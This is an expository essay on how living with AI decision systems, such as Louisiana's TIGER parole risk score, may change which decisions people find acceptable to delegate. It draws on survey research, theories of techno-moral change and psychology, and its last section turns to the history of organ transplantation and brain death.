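# How Deploying AI Changes What People Find Acceptable to Delegate

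## The question and the evidence that could answer it

Delegating a decision means handing all or part of it to someone or something else. People have always delegated to agents, experts and committees. Banks, employers and governments now also delegate to computer systems, which help decide who gets a loan or a job interview and who leaves prison early. Contact with such systems is common. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbot users over repeated sessions, cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults report using AI every day.

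Most people have moral views about which decisions should not be left to machines. They may think it is acceptable for a machine to recommend a film but not to pass a prison sentence. Such views can shift once a technology is in use, and when the technology helps cause the shift, philosophers call it techno-moral change. The question is whether living with AI decision-making leads people to think it is acceptable to delegate more decisions to machines, or fewer.

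### One decision at four levels

Take the release of a prisoner before the end of the sentence. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, offered Swiss respondents four ways of making this decision, among others, and asked which was best. Applied to a parole board, the four levels of delegation look like this:

| Level of delegation | How the release decision works |
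|---|---|
| Human only | Board members read the file and decide. No AI system takes part. |
| Human decides with AI advice | A system gives the board a recommendation. The board decides. |
| AI decides under human oversight | The system decides. A person always checks the decision and steps in if necessary. |
| AI alone | The system decides independently and automatically. |

Louisiana has moved along this scale, as the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported with Verite News. In 2018, officials began using a computerised risk score called TIGER as one of several inputs to parole decisions. In 2021 the parole board heard the case of Alonzo Allen, whose score put him at moderate risk. A warden praised his progress, one board member wondered aloud whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. A 2024 law then barred anyone with a moderate or high score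 from parole hearings. Calvin Alexander, who had the same score as Allen and a similar criminal history, lost his hearing two months before it was due.

For prisoners like Alexander, the refusal now happens at the level of AI alone, although legislators wrote the rule that makes the score binding. For low-risk prisoners, the board still decides, with the score as advice. One institution can therefore delegate different parts of a decision at different levels. Ordinary users also distinguish between the parts of a task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) analysed 2,156 written answers about AI help with nine kinds of task, and few respondents framed the matter as a choice between full automation and none. Many wanted the AI to do most of the work and leave the final approval to them. If a survey question doesn't specify which part the machine would do, respondents may each imagine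 a different arrangement.

Louisiana's law changed the practice, but its passage is not evidence that the public's standard changed. That standard is the furthest level of delegation that people judge permissible for a given decision. Keith Jones, who sat on the parole board from 2018 to 2020, accepted the score as one factor among many but objected to a score that takes away the board's authority. "Why have a parole board?" he asked. His standard is a human decision with AI advice. If ten years of the new rule led Jones and many others to think it proper for a machine to decide as long as a person checks, the public's standard would have moved up one level.

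Even a real change in what people find acceptable could happen in two ways. Someone may have believed all along that it is acceptable for a machine to decide once it makes fewer mistakes than a board. When the machine improves, she accepts its decisions on the same principle. Someone else may stop objecting through habituation, having got used to the arrangement without encountering any new reason to accept it. Both now answer "acceptable", so researchers cannot distinguish them with a survey that records only the answer.

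### Acceptability and its neighbours

Here, acceptability means a person's judgement that a practice is morally permissible. Researchers use the word inconsistently. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that even in older fields of technology research, scholars define acceptance, support and acceptability differently and disagree on whether behaviour belongs in the definition. Baumann and colleagues, for instance, describe acceptance as a willingness to use, buy or try a technology, but they asked respondents how acceptable they would find it if an AI system made the decision. Few people will ever buy or try a system that decides whether to release prisoners, so the answers for that scenario are probably closer to moral judgements than the definition suggests.

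Acceptability is most often confused with the belief that a machine performs well. Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018) measured the two separately. Respondents were asked whether a score used to help decide parole would be effective, whether it would be fair to the people assessed, and whether its use was acceptable. 49% thought it would be effective, about half thought it fair, and 42% found it acceptable. The gap between effectiveness and acceptability was far wider for an automated score of people's personal finances, which 54% thought effective and only 31% acceptable. 68% called its use unacceptable, and since 54 and 68 add up to 122, at least 22% of respondents must have believed both that the finance score would work and that companies should not use it. Proof of accuracy would do little to change their minds. Similarly, a validation study might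 persuade a voter that the parole score predicts reoffending better than the board does, without changing her belief that a person should answer for keeping another person locked up.

Trust is a readiness to rely on something, often the people in charge as much as the machine. A voter may think risk scores are legitimate in principle but distrust the corrections department that runs them. A good audit could restore her trust without changing her view of what is permissible.

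Use doesn't track approval either. A board member who is legally required to consult the score will do so whatever she thinks of it. Use and approval can also differ when people are free to choose. Dreksler and colleagues cite research in which people were consistently less willing to use autonomous AI applications themselves than to support policies allowing them. People can also become more dependent on AI without approving of it more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that, among 114 people questioned twice, more than a year apart, self-assessed dependence on AI rose while positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened.

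Resignation means putting up with a practice one still thinks is wrong because resistance seems pointless. It is the hardest to detect from outside because it looks like consent. Alexander told the reporters that prisoners had lost hope of doing anything to shorten their time, and compared the score to a brick wall. A later ProPublica report found that parole applications in Louisiana had fallen dramatically. An observer who counted applications, appeals or complaints could mistake low numbers for acceptance, when the law had removed the opportunity to object.

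### Kinds of exposure

Exposure is contact with a technology, and people can be exposed to the same risk score in very different ways. Parole board members use it, prisoners are subject to it, other Louisianans live in a state that uses it, mostly without noticing, and readers elsewhere know it from the news.

These groups learn different things. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board for four years, weighed the score against a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed courses, and would not turn someone down for a moderate rating alone. He could compare the score with the person in front of him and overrule it. Alexander saw only the result, and neither he nor the prisoners he knew had any idea how the system arrived at its scores. Newspaper readers see the cases that editors choose to print, which are disproportionately the ones that went wrong. Many people don't find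 out that a decision about them was automated, such as a job applicant whose CV a program discards before a manager looks at it.

There is no reason to expect these contacts to change opinion in the same way. In *Tailored to you*, participants in every condition rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions. But they were talking to an assistant that serves them, so their ratings are little evidence of how people react when a machine has just refused them something. A survey that measures exposure by asking whether respondents have tried ChatGPT will not distinguish between these two kinds of contact.

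### What each research design can show

A single survey measures opinion at one point in time. Pew's survey, for example, describes American adults between May 29 and June 11, 2018. Researchers often compare users with non-users in such data to estimate the effect of using AI. If users are more accepting, that does not show that use made them so, because people who already approved of AI were more likely to start using it. Surveying more people does not remove this self-selection.

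A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a new sample each time, as Baumann and colleagues did in Switzerland before and after the release of ChatGPT. It can show that a population's views have changed if the change is large enough to detect. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, the usual margin of error for a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25/1000), or about 3 percentage points either way. For the difference between two such surveys, the margin grows by a factor of √2, to about 4.4 points, so a three-point rise may be only sampling error.

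A larger rise still needs explaining, and people changing their minds is only one candidate. Older generations die and younger ones take their place. In the Pew survey, half of those aged 18 to 29 thought that computer programs could make decisions free of human bias, against 34% of those aged 50 and over. If everyone kept that opinion for life, the national figure would climb for decades without a single conversion. (They may not keep it. One survey cannot show whether the young think differently because of when they were born or because they are young.)

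Differences in question wording can also create a false trend. Pew asked about a score that helps decide on parole, while the Swiss question on acceptability was about an AI system that makes the decision. Comparing the American figure from 2018 with a Swiss figure from 2023 would therefore mean comparing two levels of delegation as well as two countries. Dreksler and colleagues add that earlier questions in a survey can affect the answers to later ones, and that a large news event, such as a public call to pause AI development, may shift opinion while the coverage lasts.

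Identical wording does not solve everything either, because the AI it refers to changes. Baumann and colleagues told both their samples to think of AI systems in use today and their obvious further developments. That description covered rather different systems in early 2022 and in the summer of 2023. A respondent could keep the same standard and still give a new answer because the systems had improved, or because she had just learned about their failures.

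A panel study questions the same people more than once, so it can show who changed and in which direction, but its results can mislead if people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) began with 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and retained 439 (37%) about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which adjusts the results using a model of who returns, but its reliability depends on how well that model captures why people left. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) interviewed museum professionals about AI in four waves, and its panel shrank from 23 people to 19. One person who withdrew had been among the strongest resisters, so the group would have looked more accepting even if nobody's views had changed. The study also suggests that yearly interviews about AI may lead participants to think about it more and to rehearse a story of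 personal growth.

Experiments deal with self-selection by assigning exposure at random. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned them to one or the other regardless of their answer. After a five-minute text conversation, those who had talked to the AI were more willing to choose it again, including those who had wanted a human. This is good evidence that contact itself changes whom people prefer to talk to, but a person can want to confide in a chatbot without having any view on whether machines may decide about other people's lives. Survey experiments randomize the description of a decision. For example, half the respondents read that a board refused parole and half that an algorithm did, and all rate the fairness of the refusal.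 The difference in their ratings isolates the effect of the decider, but it does not capture the effect of living with algorithmic decisions for years unless researchers repeat the experiment over that time.

The most direct design compares opinion before and after a deployment, or between places with and without one. Suppose that acceptance of automated parole refusals rose from 42% to 50% in Louisiana after the 2024 law, and from 42% to 47% in neighbouring Mississippi. The deployment might explain the three-point difference between the two increases, but only if opinion in both states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption may not hold in Louisiana, where the same legislature also abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after August 1, 2024, under a governor who had campaigned on the subject. A shift in opinion there could be a response to the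 algorithm, the abolition or the campaign. No other state uses risk scores in this way, so researchers can't check the result against a second deployment.

### Why medicine comes into it

There is little good long-run data on attitudes to AI. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no tracker that had followed American attitudes to AI over time. Perhaps the most detailed tracker anywhere, a monthly German survey of 1,000 people, ran from 2020 to 2024, and moral change may take longer than that. Some medical technologies have been studied for longer. Organ transplantation and in vitro fertilisation met moral objections when they were new and later became routine, and pollsters and scholars followed them for decades. These cases can help show how fast judgements move after a technology arrives, and whether people revise their principles or merely stop thinking about them.

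The analogy is limited because in both medical cases the public was judging a procedure, and mostly doctors, patients and families still decided whether to carry it out. Growing acceptance of IVF shows that people can come to approve of a new way of making a child, but not that they will approve of a new kind of decision-maker. A patient also usually consents to treatment and hopes to gain from it, whereas Alexander neither consented to his score nor hoped to gain from it. Selection is another problem, since a technology that the public rejects early may never become ordinary enough to study in the same way. Acceptance can also fall. Dreksler and colleagues cite research showing that public opinion of nuclear power worsened after the Fukushima accident.

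## How a technology in use can change moral judgement

Writers have long noticed that new tools alter morals, but step-by-step accounts of how this happens are more recent, and many start from the work of the Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra. In *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics*, Swierstra and Rip (2007) collected the arguments that recur in debates about emerging technologies, and noted that particular issues arise when people delegate agency to smart devices. In *Exploring techno-moral change*, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009) pointed out that people in such debates judge a planned technology by their current moral standards, which the technology may change once it is in use. They proposed writing alternative scenarios in which technology and morals develop together, so that the public could consider the possible changes when deliberating. Their worked example was a pill against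 obesity that did not yet exist.

Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, explain the theory behind the method. On Swierstra's view, morality is mostly unconscious routine, which people notice only when someone breaks a norm, two routines conflict, or the routines can't handle a problem. A new technology can turn a "cool" routine into a "hot" subject of argument, and the argument may end in a new routine that also cools. Few people had ever stated the rule that an official, not a machine, should decide whether a family gets a council flat, because until recently nobody could break it. Once a city can, residents have to work out whether they believe in the rule, and why.

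In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, Swierstra (2013) calls these stages destabilisation and restabilisation, and says that the change usually affects groups of connected norms rather than single ones. The rule about the council flat, for example, is connected to beliefs about whom to blame for a mistake, what a fair hearing involves and what an official is for. Nickel and colleagues also distinguish three levels of change: general values, such as fairness; principles, such as a right to a human hearing; and judgements about particular cases. A survey that asks whether one use of AI is acceptable records a judgement about a particular case, which can change while the value and the principle stay the same.

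### Six mechanisms

In 2023, John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra published a list of six mechanisms of techno-moral change, grouped into three domains. They address changes in what people believe and do, and take no position on whether moral truth itself ever changes. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, call the list the most comprehensive to date. In the decisional domain, technology changes people's options and the drawbacks of each option. In the relational domain, it makes new relationships possible, changes what people expect of each other, and shifts the balance of power. In the perceptual domain, it supplies new information, images and metaphors.

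An invented case can show how all six might affect delegation. Suppose three city officers rank 4,000 applicants for public housing by need, and the city buys an AI system that can do the ranking.

Buying the system gives the city the option of revising the list every night. The officers used to revise it once a year, because three people could not read 4,000 files more often than that. If a family's situation worsened in March and nobody noticed until January, the family was unlucky. Now the same delay would result from someone's choice not to automate the list, and the family can ask for a justification. Danaher and Sætra observe that mobile phones removed an excuse in a similar way. People who had only a landline were unavailable when they went out, while someone with a phone in their pocket has to explain why they didn't answer. An option for one person can also remove an option from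 another. A court that orders a driver to fit an alcohol interlock takes away the option of driving drunk. If the city locks the nightly ranking, officers can no longer make an exception for a family whose trouble the criteria don't cover.

Contraception is the standard example of a technology that changed moral judgement by reducing an act's drawbacks. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that it cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%. Sex outside marriage became less risky, and in time far fewer people thought it shameful. In the housing office, the system most obviously saves officers time, but it can also spare them distress. An officer who has to tell a mother of three that she will wait another two years may be glad to let the system send the letter. Danaher and Sætra also hypothesize that technology tends to reduce the drawbacks people face immediately and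 increase those they notice only later. Long-haul holidays seemed harmless until people understood what flying did to the climate. Similarly, the city might save money for ten years and then find that nobody on its staff knows how to assess need without the system. Judgements that had grown more favourable could then reverse.

AI may also create a new kind of relationship, since an applicant now deals with something that is not a person. Some philosophers think that people can have valuable relationships with machines, while others reply that machines lack the mutuality and respect that make human relationships good. An applicant's view of delegation depends on whether she feels owed a judgement from somebody who could imagine losing a home. An applicant who comes to treat the system as able to listen and explain may no longer feel owed this. Another may find the imitation of listening insulting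 and object more strongly than she would to a plain form.

Technology also changes existing relationships by altering what people expect of one another. Once email made prompt replies normal, colleagues could be criticised for replying slowly. Washing machines reduced the time needed for each load, but some scholars argue that they also raised the standard of cleanliness, so that women did no less housework. If a city uses a system that ranks an applicant in a second, an officer who deliberates for three weeks may start to look neglectful. Officers' duties to their employer could also shift, with a memo required only when they depart from the ranking. The city has to justify delegating the decision at first, but after a few years anyone who wants a human to make it may have to justify that instead.

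Technology can shift the balance of power in either direction. Danaher and Sætra describe research by the sociologist Stephen Barley on car sales in the United States. Before about 2000, customers knew little about prices and found it hard to leave a negotiation, and salespeople often lied to them. Once customers could compare dealers online and end a negotiation by hanging up the phone, salespeople bargained more honestly. A housing system with published criteria might similarly give applicants more power by letting them check their position on the list. But if only the supplier understood how the system worked, both applicants and the city would depend on a private company. Residents might then object to the company's power but not to machine decisions in general.

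The perceptual mechanism is the least tangible. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that ultrasound changed how parents see a foetus, by presenting it as a separate being and a possible patient. The images don't affect everyone in the same way, and they probably reinforce the view of someone who already believes that a foetus deserves protection. In the housing office, the system's records might show for the first time that one officer consistently ranks single men lower than her colleagues do. Residents who had thought human judgement wise could begin to think it erratic, although the same records could expose the machine's mistakes just as clearly. Sætra's term "robotomorphy" describes a further change in perception, in which people begin to understand human beings on the model of robots and regard any departure from calculation as a defect. People who think that way have little reason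 to want a human to make the decision.

Danaher and Sætra don't rank the mechanisms, and they note that one technology can set off all six. They also describe effects that spread from one practice to another. On one economist's account, contraception first weakened the taboo on sex outside marriage. Some of the unmarried couples who then had sex had children, and as such births became common, the stigma on them faded too. By analogy, people in a city who become comfortable with automated housing lists might come to find automated evictions less shocking.

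### Concepts that stretch

Hopster and colleagues argue that the list leaves out the role of concepts. In their view, a new option or image has no definite moral consequence until people apply a concept to it. They distinguish three versions of this claim. The weak version is that moral change often happens through concepts but need not. The moderate version, which they find plausible, is that moral change always involves applying a moral concept to something new, as when people move from expecting quick replies to believing in a duty to reply. The strong version adds that the concept itself must change. The best-known example of conceptual change is brain death, a new concept that allowed surgeons to take organs from patients whose hearts were still beating without giving up the rule that donors must be dead.

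What people count as a human decision could change in a similar way. Suppose most residents firmly believe that a person must decide who gets a flat, and the city employs an officer who approves 400 rankings a day with one click each. If residents count this as a human decision, the practice has moved from human decision with AI advice almost to AI alone without any change in their principle. A survey that asked "Should a person make the final decision?" would get the same answer every year. To detect the change, researchers would have to describe the officer's work and ask residents whether it counts as a human decision.

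Concepts can also hold back moral change. Hopster and colleagues give the example of moral agency, which people usually reserve for human beings. Someone who believes that only a moral agent may judge another person, and that machines are not moral agents, has a reason to refuse to delegate such judgements to a machine, however accurate it becomes. Hopster and colleagues suggest that legal and political institutions may likewise both enable and block moral change.

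### Uncertainty, and who feels it

Nickel and colleagues accept that technology disturbs moral routines but doubt that this explains much. People might change their routines without turmoil, adjusting to the contraceptive pill much as they adjust to moving from the country to the city. The mere prospect of a technology can also cause turmoil before any routine has changed. For example, a chip for selecting children's traits could make people hold more firmly to their present values before anyone had used it. Sometimes a technology leaves several moral outlooks side by side, as Google Glass did with ideas of privacy, rather than replacing an old outlook with a new one.

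One explanation for why moral judgements change is that disruptive technologies create moral uncertainty. People do not know which values apply to their situation or how to apply them, and they find this distressing. On this account, they respond with moral inquiry, a shared search for concepts and rules that fit. The home pregnancy test, which arrived in the late 1970s, is an example. Until then, a woman who wanted medical confirmation of a pregnancy needed a doctor. Many users welcomed the chance to find out in private, but magazines and health officials linked the test with promiscuity, and some women travelled to another town to buy one. As the movement for women's reproductive rights succeeded, the stigma gave way to approval of women who took charge of their own bodies.

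The disruption was uneven, which Nickel and colleagues call differential disruption. The contraceptive pill raised one question for unmarried students, another for doctors who wondered whether it was medicine, and others for Catholics and for Black women, many of whom had reason to distrust birth control programmes run by white officials. Users had to decide what to do, while people less directly involved mostly took political positions. In the housing example, an officer might wonder whether she may sign a ranking she has not checked, and an applicant might wonder whom he can appeal to. A resident who owns his home can be for or against AI without facing either question. A city-wide average would combine all these people's views, and most would come from residents like him.

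The theory makes measurement difficult. In the cases Nickel and colleagues studied, recorded uncertainty began some years after the technology was introduced and eventually ended, even where public controversy continued. A survey in the first year could be too early to detect the uncertainty, and one in the twentieth could find only entrenched positions. Nickel and colleagues add that social media may cause disruption by dividing people into groups that no longer share an inquiry. If half the residents became more favourable to automated housing decisions and the other half became equally more hostile, the city's average opinion would not change.

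### What counts as a change in values

People may come to approve of machine decisions without changing their values, because they may be applying an old principle to a better machine. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) shows that whether values have changed also depends on what one means by a value. Many psychologists treat values as stable parts of a personality. In Shalom Schwartz's influential theory, everyone shares the same ten basic values, so no new value can appear and only their order of importance can change. Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values would change largely as one generation replaces another. Other studies have found changes later in life, for instance after migration or a financial crisis. Sociologists more often treat values as shared cultural facts. On this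 view, a value can arise for the first time, change its meaning, gain or lose importance, or gain or lose adherents.

Personal and social values can differ. Van de Poel draws on Cristina Bicchieri's account of pluralistic ignorance, in which nearly everyone privately dislikes a norm but follows it because they believe others support it. Surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, for example, found low personal support for female genital cutting although the practice was widespread. A city's residents could similarly have misgivings about automated housing decisions, each believing that no one else does. Or many could be privately content to let the machine decide but embarrassed to say so.

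van de Poel suggests thinking of values as beliefs about what is good. A change in values can then be justified in the way that a change in other beliefs can, by new information or experience. This matters for new technologies in particular, because nobody has experience of living with them at the start. Acceptance that comes from learning can be justified in this way, and acceptance that comes from habituation cannot.

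### Direction, and explanation after the fact

In the housing example, each mechanism could make delegation seem either more or less acceptable. Lower costs, for instance, could persuade residents that refusing to automate is wasteful or that the city cares only about money. The theory is consistent with both results, which is a serious weakness if it is meant to forecast opinion.

Historical cases don't make such changes easy to predict. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora et al., 2022) examined four episodes of radical moral change and found no uniform structure. In its account of duelling, British duellists gradually exchanged swords for pistols during the eighteenth century. Swordsmanship took years of aristocratic training, but a middle-class man could fire a pistol. As tradesmen joined in, duelling lost the exclusiveness that had made it a proof of gentlemanly honour,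 and by the middle of the nineteenth century it had died out. An observer in 1780 who knew that pistols were easier to use and killed fewer duellists would probably have predicted more duelling. Even in hindsight, the explanation is open to dispute. The historian Robert Shoemaker, whose data on London the paper uses, found that the great majority of duellists remained gentlemen, and he attributes the decline to a gentler ideal of honour.

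Van de Poel suggests that the contraceptive pill allowed people to act on views about sex that were already spreading. The share of Americans who judged premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s, but he notes that condoms had been available since the Middle Ages without causing a sexual revolution. In the Netherlands, personal values had apparently started to shift before the pill arrived around 1963. People accepted the pill more readily because women could take it for reasons unconnected with casual sex, and because doctors expected it to reduce abortions. The abortion rate hardly changed, however. The pill did prevent unplanned pregnancies, but it also led people to see pregnancy as something to plan, so they became less willing to accept the unplanned ones that still occurred.

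Technology can also make moral norms last. Hopster and colleagues cite research comparing societies that traditionally farmed with ploughs and societies that used hoes and digging sticks. Ploughing needs upper-body strength and is hard to combine with childcare, so it became men's work. Plough societies still have less equal gender norms, a small but robust effect that remains after controlling for income, religion, family structure and other factors. For delegation, this suggests that early arrangements may matter for a long time. If a city dismisses its housing officers, rewrites its forms for the machine and trains no successors, it will be harder to return to human decisions later, whatever its residents come to think.

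The fourth case was unfinished when the study appeared. Attitudes to animals in Western countries had grown more sympathetic while meat production kept rising. Technology contributed to both trends, since industrial farming hid the animals' suffering from the public and activists' cameras exposed it. Hopster and colleagues concluded that firm predictions might be premature. Van de Poel goes further and argues that there are no general laws of value change, only mechanisms that may or may not operate in a particular case. *Future value change*, which belongs to a field that studies how values might develop, aims only to identify "realistic possibilities". In one clear case, principles withstood a technology. *Forging a fit between technology and morality* (2010), a history of the Dutch debate on organ transplants, found that bodily integrity and self-determination held up so well that they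 contributed to a shortage of donor organs.

The theory mostly explains change after it has happened, but it does support some conditional predictions. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants, whose work on slavery Hopster and colleagues apply to meat, argues that people find it easier to condemn a practice when they can see a workable alternative. If he is right, objections to automated housing decisions should last longer in a city where people can still have a human decide their case than in one that has ended that option, even if the two cities' systems perform equally well. Researchers could test this, and the result might contradict the theory.

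### Why the familiar comes to look right

Psychology gives firmer grounds for predicting which way moral judgement will shift. Several experiments suggest that people approve more of a practice simply because it exists, is common or has just come into force.

*The existence bias* (Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall, 2009) reports five studies of whether people treat the mere existence of something as evidence that it is good. Participants rated an arrangement more favourably when the researchers presented it as the current one than when they presented it as an alternative. In another study, participants found a form more attractive the more common the researchers said it was. Preferring a long-standing policy can be reasonable, since it may have lasted because it works. That reasoning is a weaker explanation for the second result, because how common a shape is isn't evidence of its beauty.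 Still, several of the outcomes were matters of taste, including how something tasted in the last study, so the findings may not extend to moral judgements such as whether a machine should be allowed to decide who gets a home.

Lindström and colleagues (2018) tested moral judgements directly in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic in the Stability and Change of Moral Norms*. In nine experiments, participants watched other people behave altruistically or selfishly in a group interaction, and the researchers varied how common each behaviour was. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common than when they were rare. They also judged common behaviour faster. The researchers then simulated a population that judges behaviour to be more moral when it is common, and found that its norms stayed stable for long periods and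 then changed suddenly.

If people also judge AI decisions by how common they are, approval may not rise steadily with use. While human decisions are the norm, people would tend to favour them and see early adopters as deviant. Approval would shift towards AI once enough cities had automated. But the effect depends on how common people think AI decisions are. A bank that silently screens loan applications by computer makes the practice more common without making it seem so, and a few heavily publicised systems could make it seem more common than it is. The experiments were also brief, and participants judged how individuals behaved towards one another, so it is unclear whether the effect carries over to an institution's choice of decision-maker.

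*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies of real changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new restrictions on smoking in Ontario, and the inauguration of Donald Trump in 2017. Each study compared people's responses in the days just before the change took effect with responses in the days just after. People viewed each change more favourably once it had taken effect. After the Ontario restrictions began, smokers also recalled having done less of their smoking in the places the restrictions covered.

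The short interval is the strength of the design. Everyone already knew the changes were coming, and a few days was too little time to learn much about how they worked. Approval that grows this quickly looks like rationalisation, meaning that people come to see a situation more favourably because they have to live with it. But the short interval leaves it unclear whether the effect lasts. The changes also had public starting dates, which many AI systems lack, and people can't rationalise a machine's decision-making if they don't know it has begun.

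*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) reports a different pattern. In an experiment before the US Supreme Court's ruling of June 2015, participants who read that a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage was likely became more supportive themselves and also thought that other Americans were more supportive. A five-wave panel study then followed 1,063 people through the actual ruling. After the ruling, participants thought public support for same-sex marriage was higher than before, but their own attitudes did not change. A separate dataset, with different people before and after the ruling, showed the same pattern.

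The results may differ from Laurin's because of the subject. Many Americans had argued about same-sex marriage for years, while few people probably had settled convictions about water bottles. Trump is harder to explain this way, since opinions of him were strong. Most people have probably thought little about automated housing lists, so their views may be easier to change than views on marriage. Even then, Tankard and Paluck's study is a reason to ask people both what they think and what they believe most others think. If a government legalises automated decisions and residents conclude that everyone else approves, complaints may fall because each objector feels alone.

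### What pushes the other way

Using a technology also gives people reasons to object to it, most plainly when it visibly fails. Nickel and colleagues mention the software that carmakers used to evade emissions tests. It caused widespread indignation and very little moral uncertainty, because people already had a norm against cheating and could see that it applied. If reporters found that a coding error had made the housing system rank disabled applicants too low, residents could condemn it with the moral ideas they already have. How far the condemnation would spread is less certain. Some would blame the programmers, some would blame the city, and others would conclude that no machine should do this work.

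People may also oppose a technology because it threatens their interests. Many prospective parents welcomed the home pregnancy test, but doctors did not support it at first, and in 1976 a practitioner wrote to the *American Journal of Public Health* to demand legislation against "such potentially dangerous kits". The test took a task and some authority away from the medical profession. Housing officers might react similarly, and they would be well placed to collect examples of the system's mistakes. An interested party's objection can still be correct. Nickel and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' concern was partly warranted, since the earliest kits were complicated to use.

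Opposition may also grow because the practice has become concrete. A resident asked in advance about "AI in public services" might picture shorter queues. A year later, she may know a neighbour who received a two-line refusal and could find nobody to explain it. In the study by Hopster and colleagues, farm footage had this effect on some consumers, who had known in a general way where meat came from. Concreteness can also reduce opposition, for example if the resident had imagined a robot judge and finds a tolerable web form instead. Predicting the effect therefore requires knowing what people imagined beforehand, which few surveys ask about.

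### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations can now compete. One is habituation. Another is learning, in which people find out how the practice works and judge it by standards they already held or have revised for reasons they can state. The third is backlash, in which use leads people to reject the practice more strongly than the evidence of its performance would. The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect after a system comes into use:

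| Observation | Habituation | Learning | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in acceptability | Rises with time and repeated contact | Rises or falls with the quality of the decisions people know about | Falls, especially among those who lose money, control or status |
| Effect of good or bad performance | Little, as long as use is uneventful | Large | Failures count heavily and successes hardly at all |
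| After a serious failure | A dip, then recovery as people stop thinking about it | A fall that lasts until people have evidence of a repair | A fall that continues after the repair |
| Other uses of AI | Acceptance spreads to uses that look similar | Acceptance spreads only where the evidence is relevant | Distrust spreads, even to systems with good records |
| Reasons people give | "It's normal now" | Specific facts about errors, appeals or fairness | Particular victims, or a right that no performance could outweigh |

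The best way to separate the explanations would be to compare places where people have had equal exposure to AI systems but the systems have performed differently. Suppose two cities automate their housing lists in the same year, 40% of residents in each find this acceptable at the start, and independent audits later show that one system is fair and the other badly biased. If acceptance rose to 55% in both cities after five years, that would favour habituation. If it rose to 55% in the city with the fair system and fell to 30% in the other, learning would be the better explanation, provided that residents knew about the audits. A fall to 30% in both would suggest a backlash. A fall only in the city with the biased system would be ambiguous, because either learning or a backlash could produce it. To tell which it was, researchers would have to wait until the city repaired the system and see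 whether opinion recovered.

Timing is another clue. A jump within days of an announced start, like the ones Laurin found, happens too fast for people to have learned much. A slow rise is harder to interpret, since habituation, learning and generational change all take time. The reasons in the table's last row are weaker evidence than they look, because people who have simply got used to something can usually give an interviewer a respectable argument for it. A better check is to give them new evidence against the practice. Someone who accepted the housing system because it made few mistakes should reconsider after learning that it makes many.

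## Organ transplantation and the new definition of death

Organ transplantation has a longer record than any AI system, and it tested one of the firmest moral rules, the rule against killing. In the mid-1960s, doctors and courts generally treated anyone with a beating heart as alive, so a surgeon who removed that heart would have been killing the patient. Surgeons now routinely take organs from people whose hearts are still beating, and about nine in ten Americans and Danes support organ donation. It is less clear whether people changed the rule or their idea of who is already dead.

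### Why taking a beating heart looked like killing

In the first successful kidney transplant, in 1954, the donor was the patient's identical twin. When surgeons turned to dead donors, they used people whose hearts had stopped. The Institute of Medicine's *Non-Heart-Beating Organ Transplantation* (1997) recounts that American state laws already let physicians determine death by their own professional custom, but they were reluctant to pronounce it while the heart still worked. Waiting for the heart to stop damaged the organs. A kidney could be used after some time without blood, though it often worked poorly, but surgeons had to remove a heart or liver very quickly. The best source was a patient with a hopeless brain injury whose blood was still circulating because a ventilator had taken over breathing.

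American courts had no doubt that such a patient was alive. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas heard a case about a married couple in a car crash. The husband died at the scene, and the wife lay unconscious in hospital for 17 days before she died. A petitioner argued that they had died at the same moment because neither had regained consciousness. The court rejected the argument and held that an unconscious person who is breathing is not dead.

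Many doctors felt the same. *Crossing the Rubicon* (MacDonald, 2017), a history of the period, recounts that the American surgeon James Hardy was ready to attempt the first human heart transplant in 1964, but nobody on his team would switch off the potential donor's ventilator. Christiaan Barnard performed the first one in Cape Town in December 1967. He used the heart of Denise Darvall, whose brain injury a neurosurgeon had judged untreatable, and the recipient lived for 18 days. By June 1968 surgeons around the world had transplanted 23 hearts, and only one recipient had survived for six months. Harry Windsor, an Australian surgeon, wrote that Darvall's fate was sealed when a doctor gave up hope for her, not when the ventilator stopped, and he warned that such predictions could be wrong. Five months later he performed Australia's first heart transplant.

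In August 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed a new criterion for death. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, describes a patient who does not respond even to intense pain, makes no movement, has no reflexes and does not try to breathe when doctors turn the ventilator off for three minutes. A flat electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, confirms the diagnosis. Doctors must rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs, and repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later.

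The committee also said that doctors should declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, it explained, they would be turning it off on someone who was, under the strict application of the law, "still alive". Its members therefore knew that the law still counted these patients as alive when they asked doctors to declare them dead. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog argues that the committee was confident it could identify patients who would never wake up, but tentative about calling them dead.

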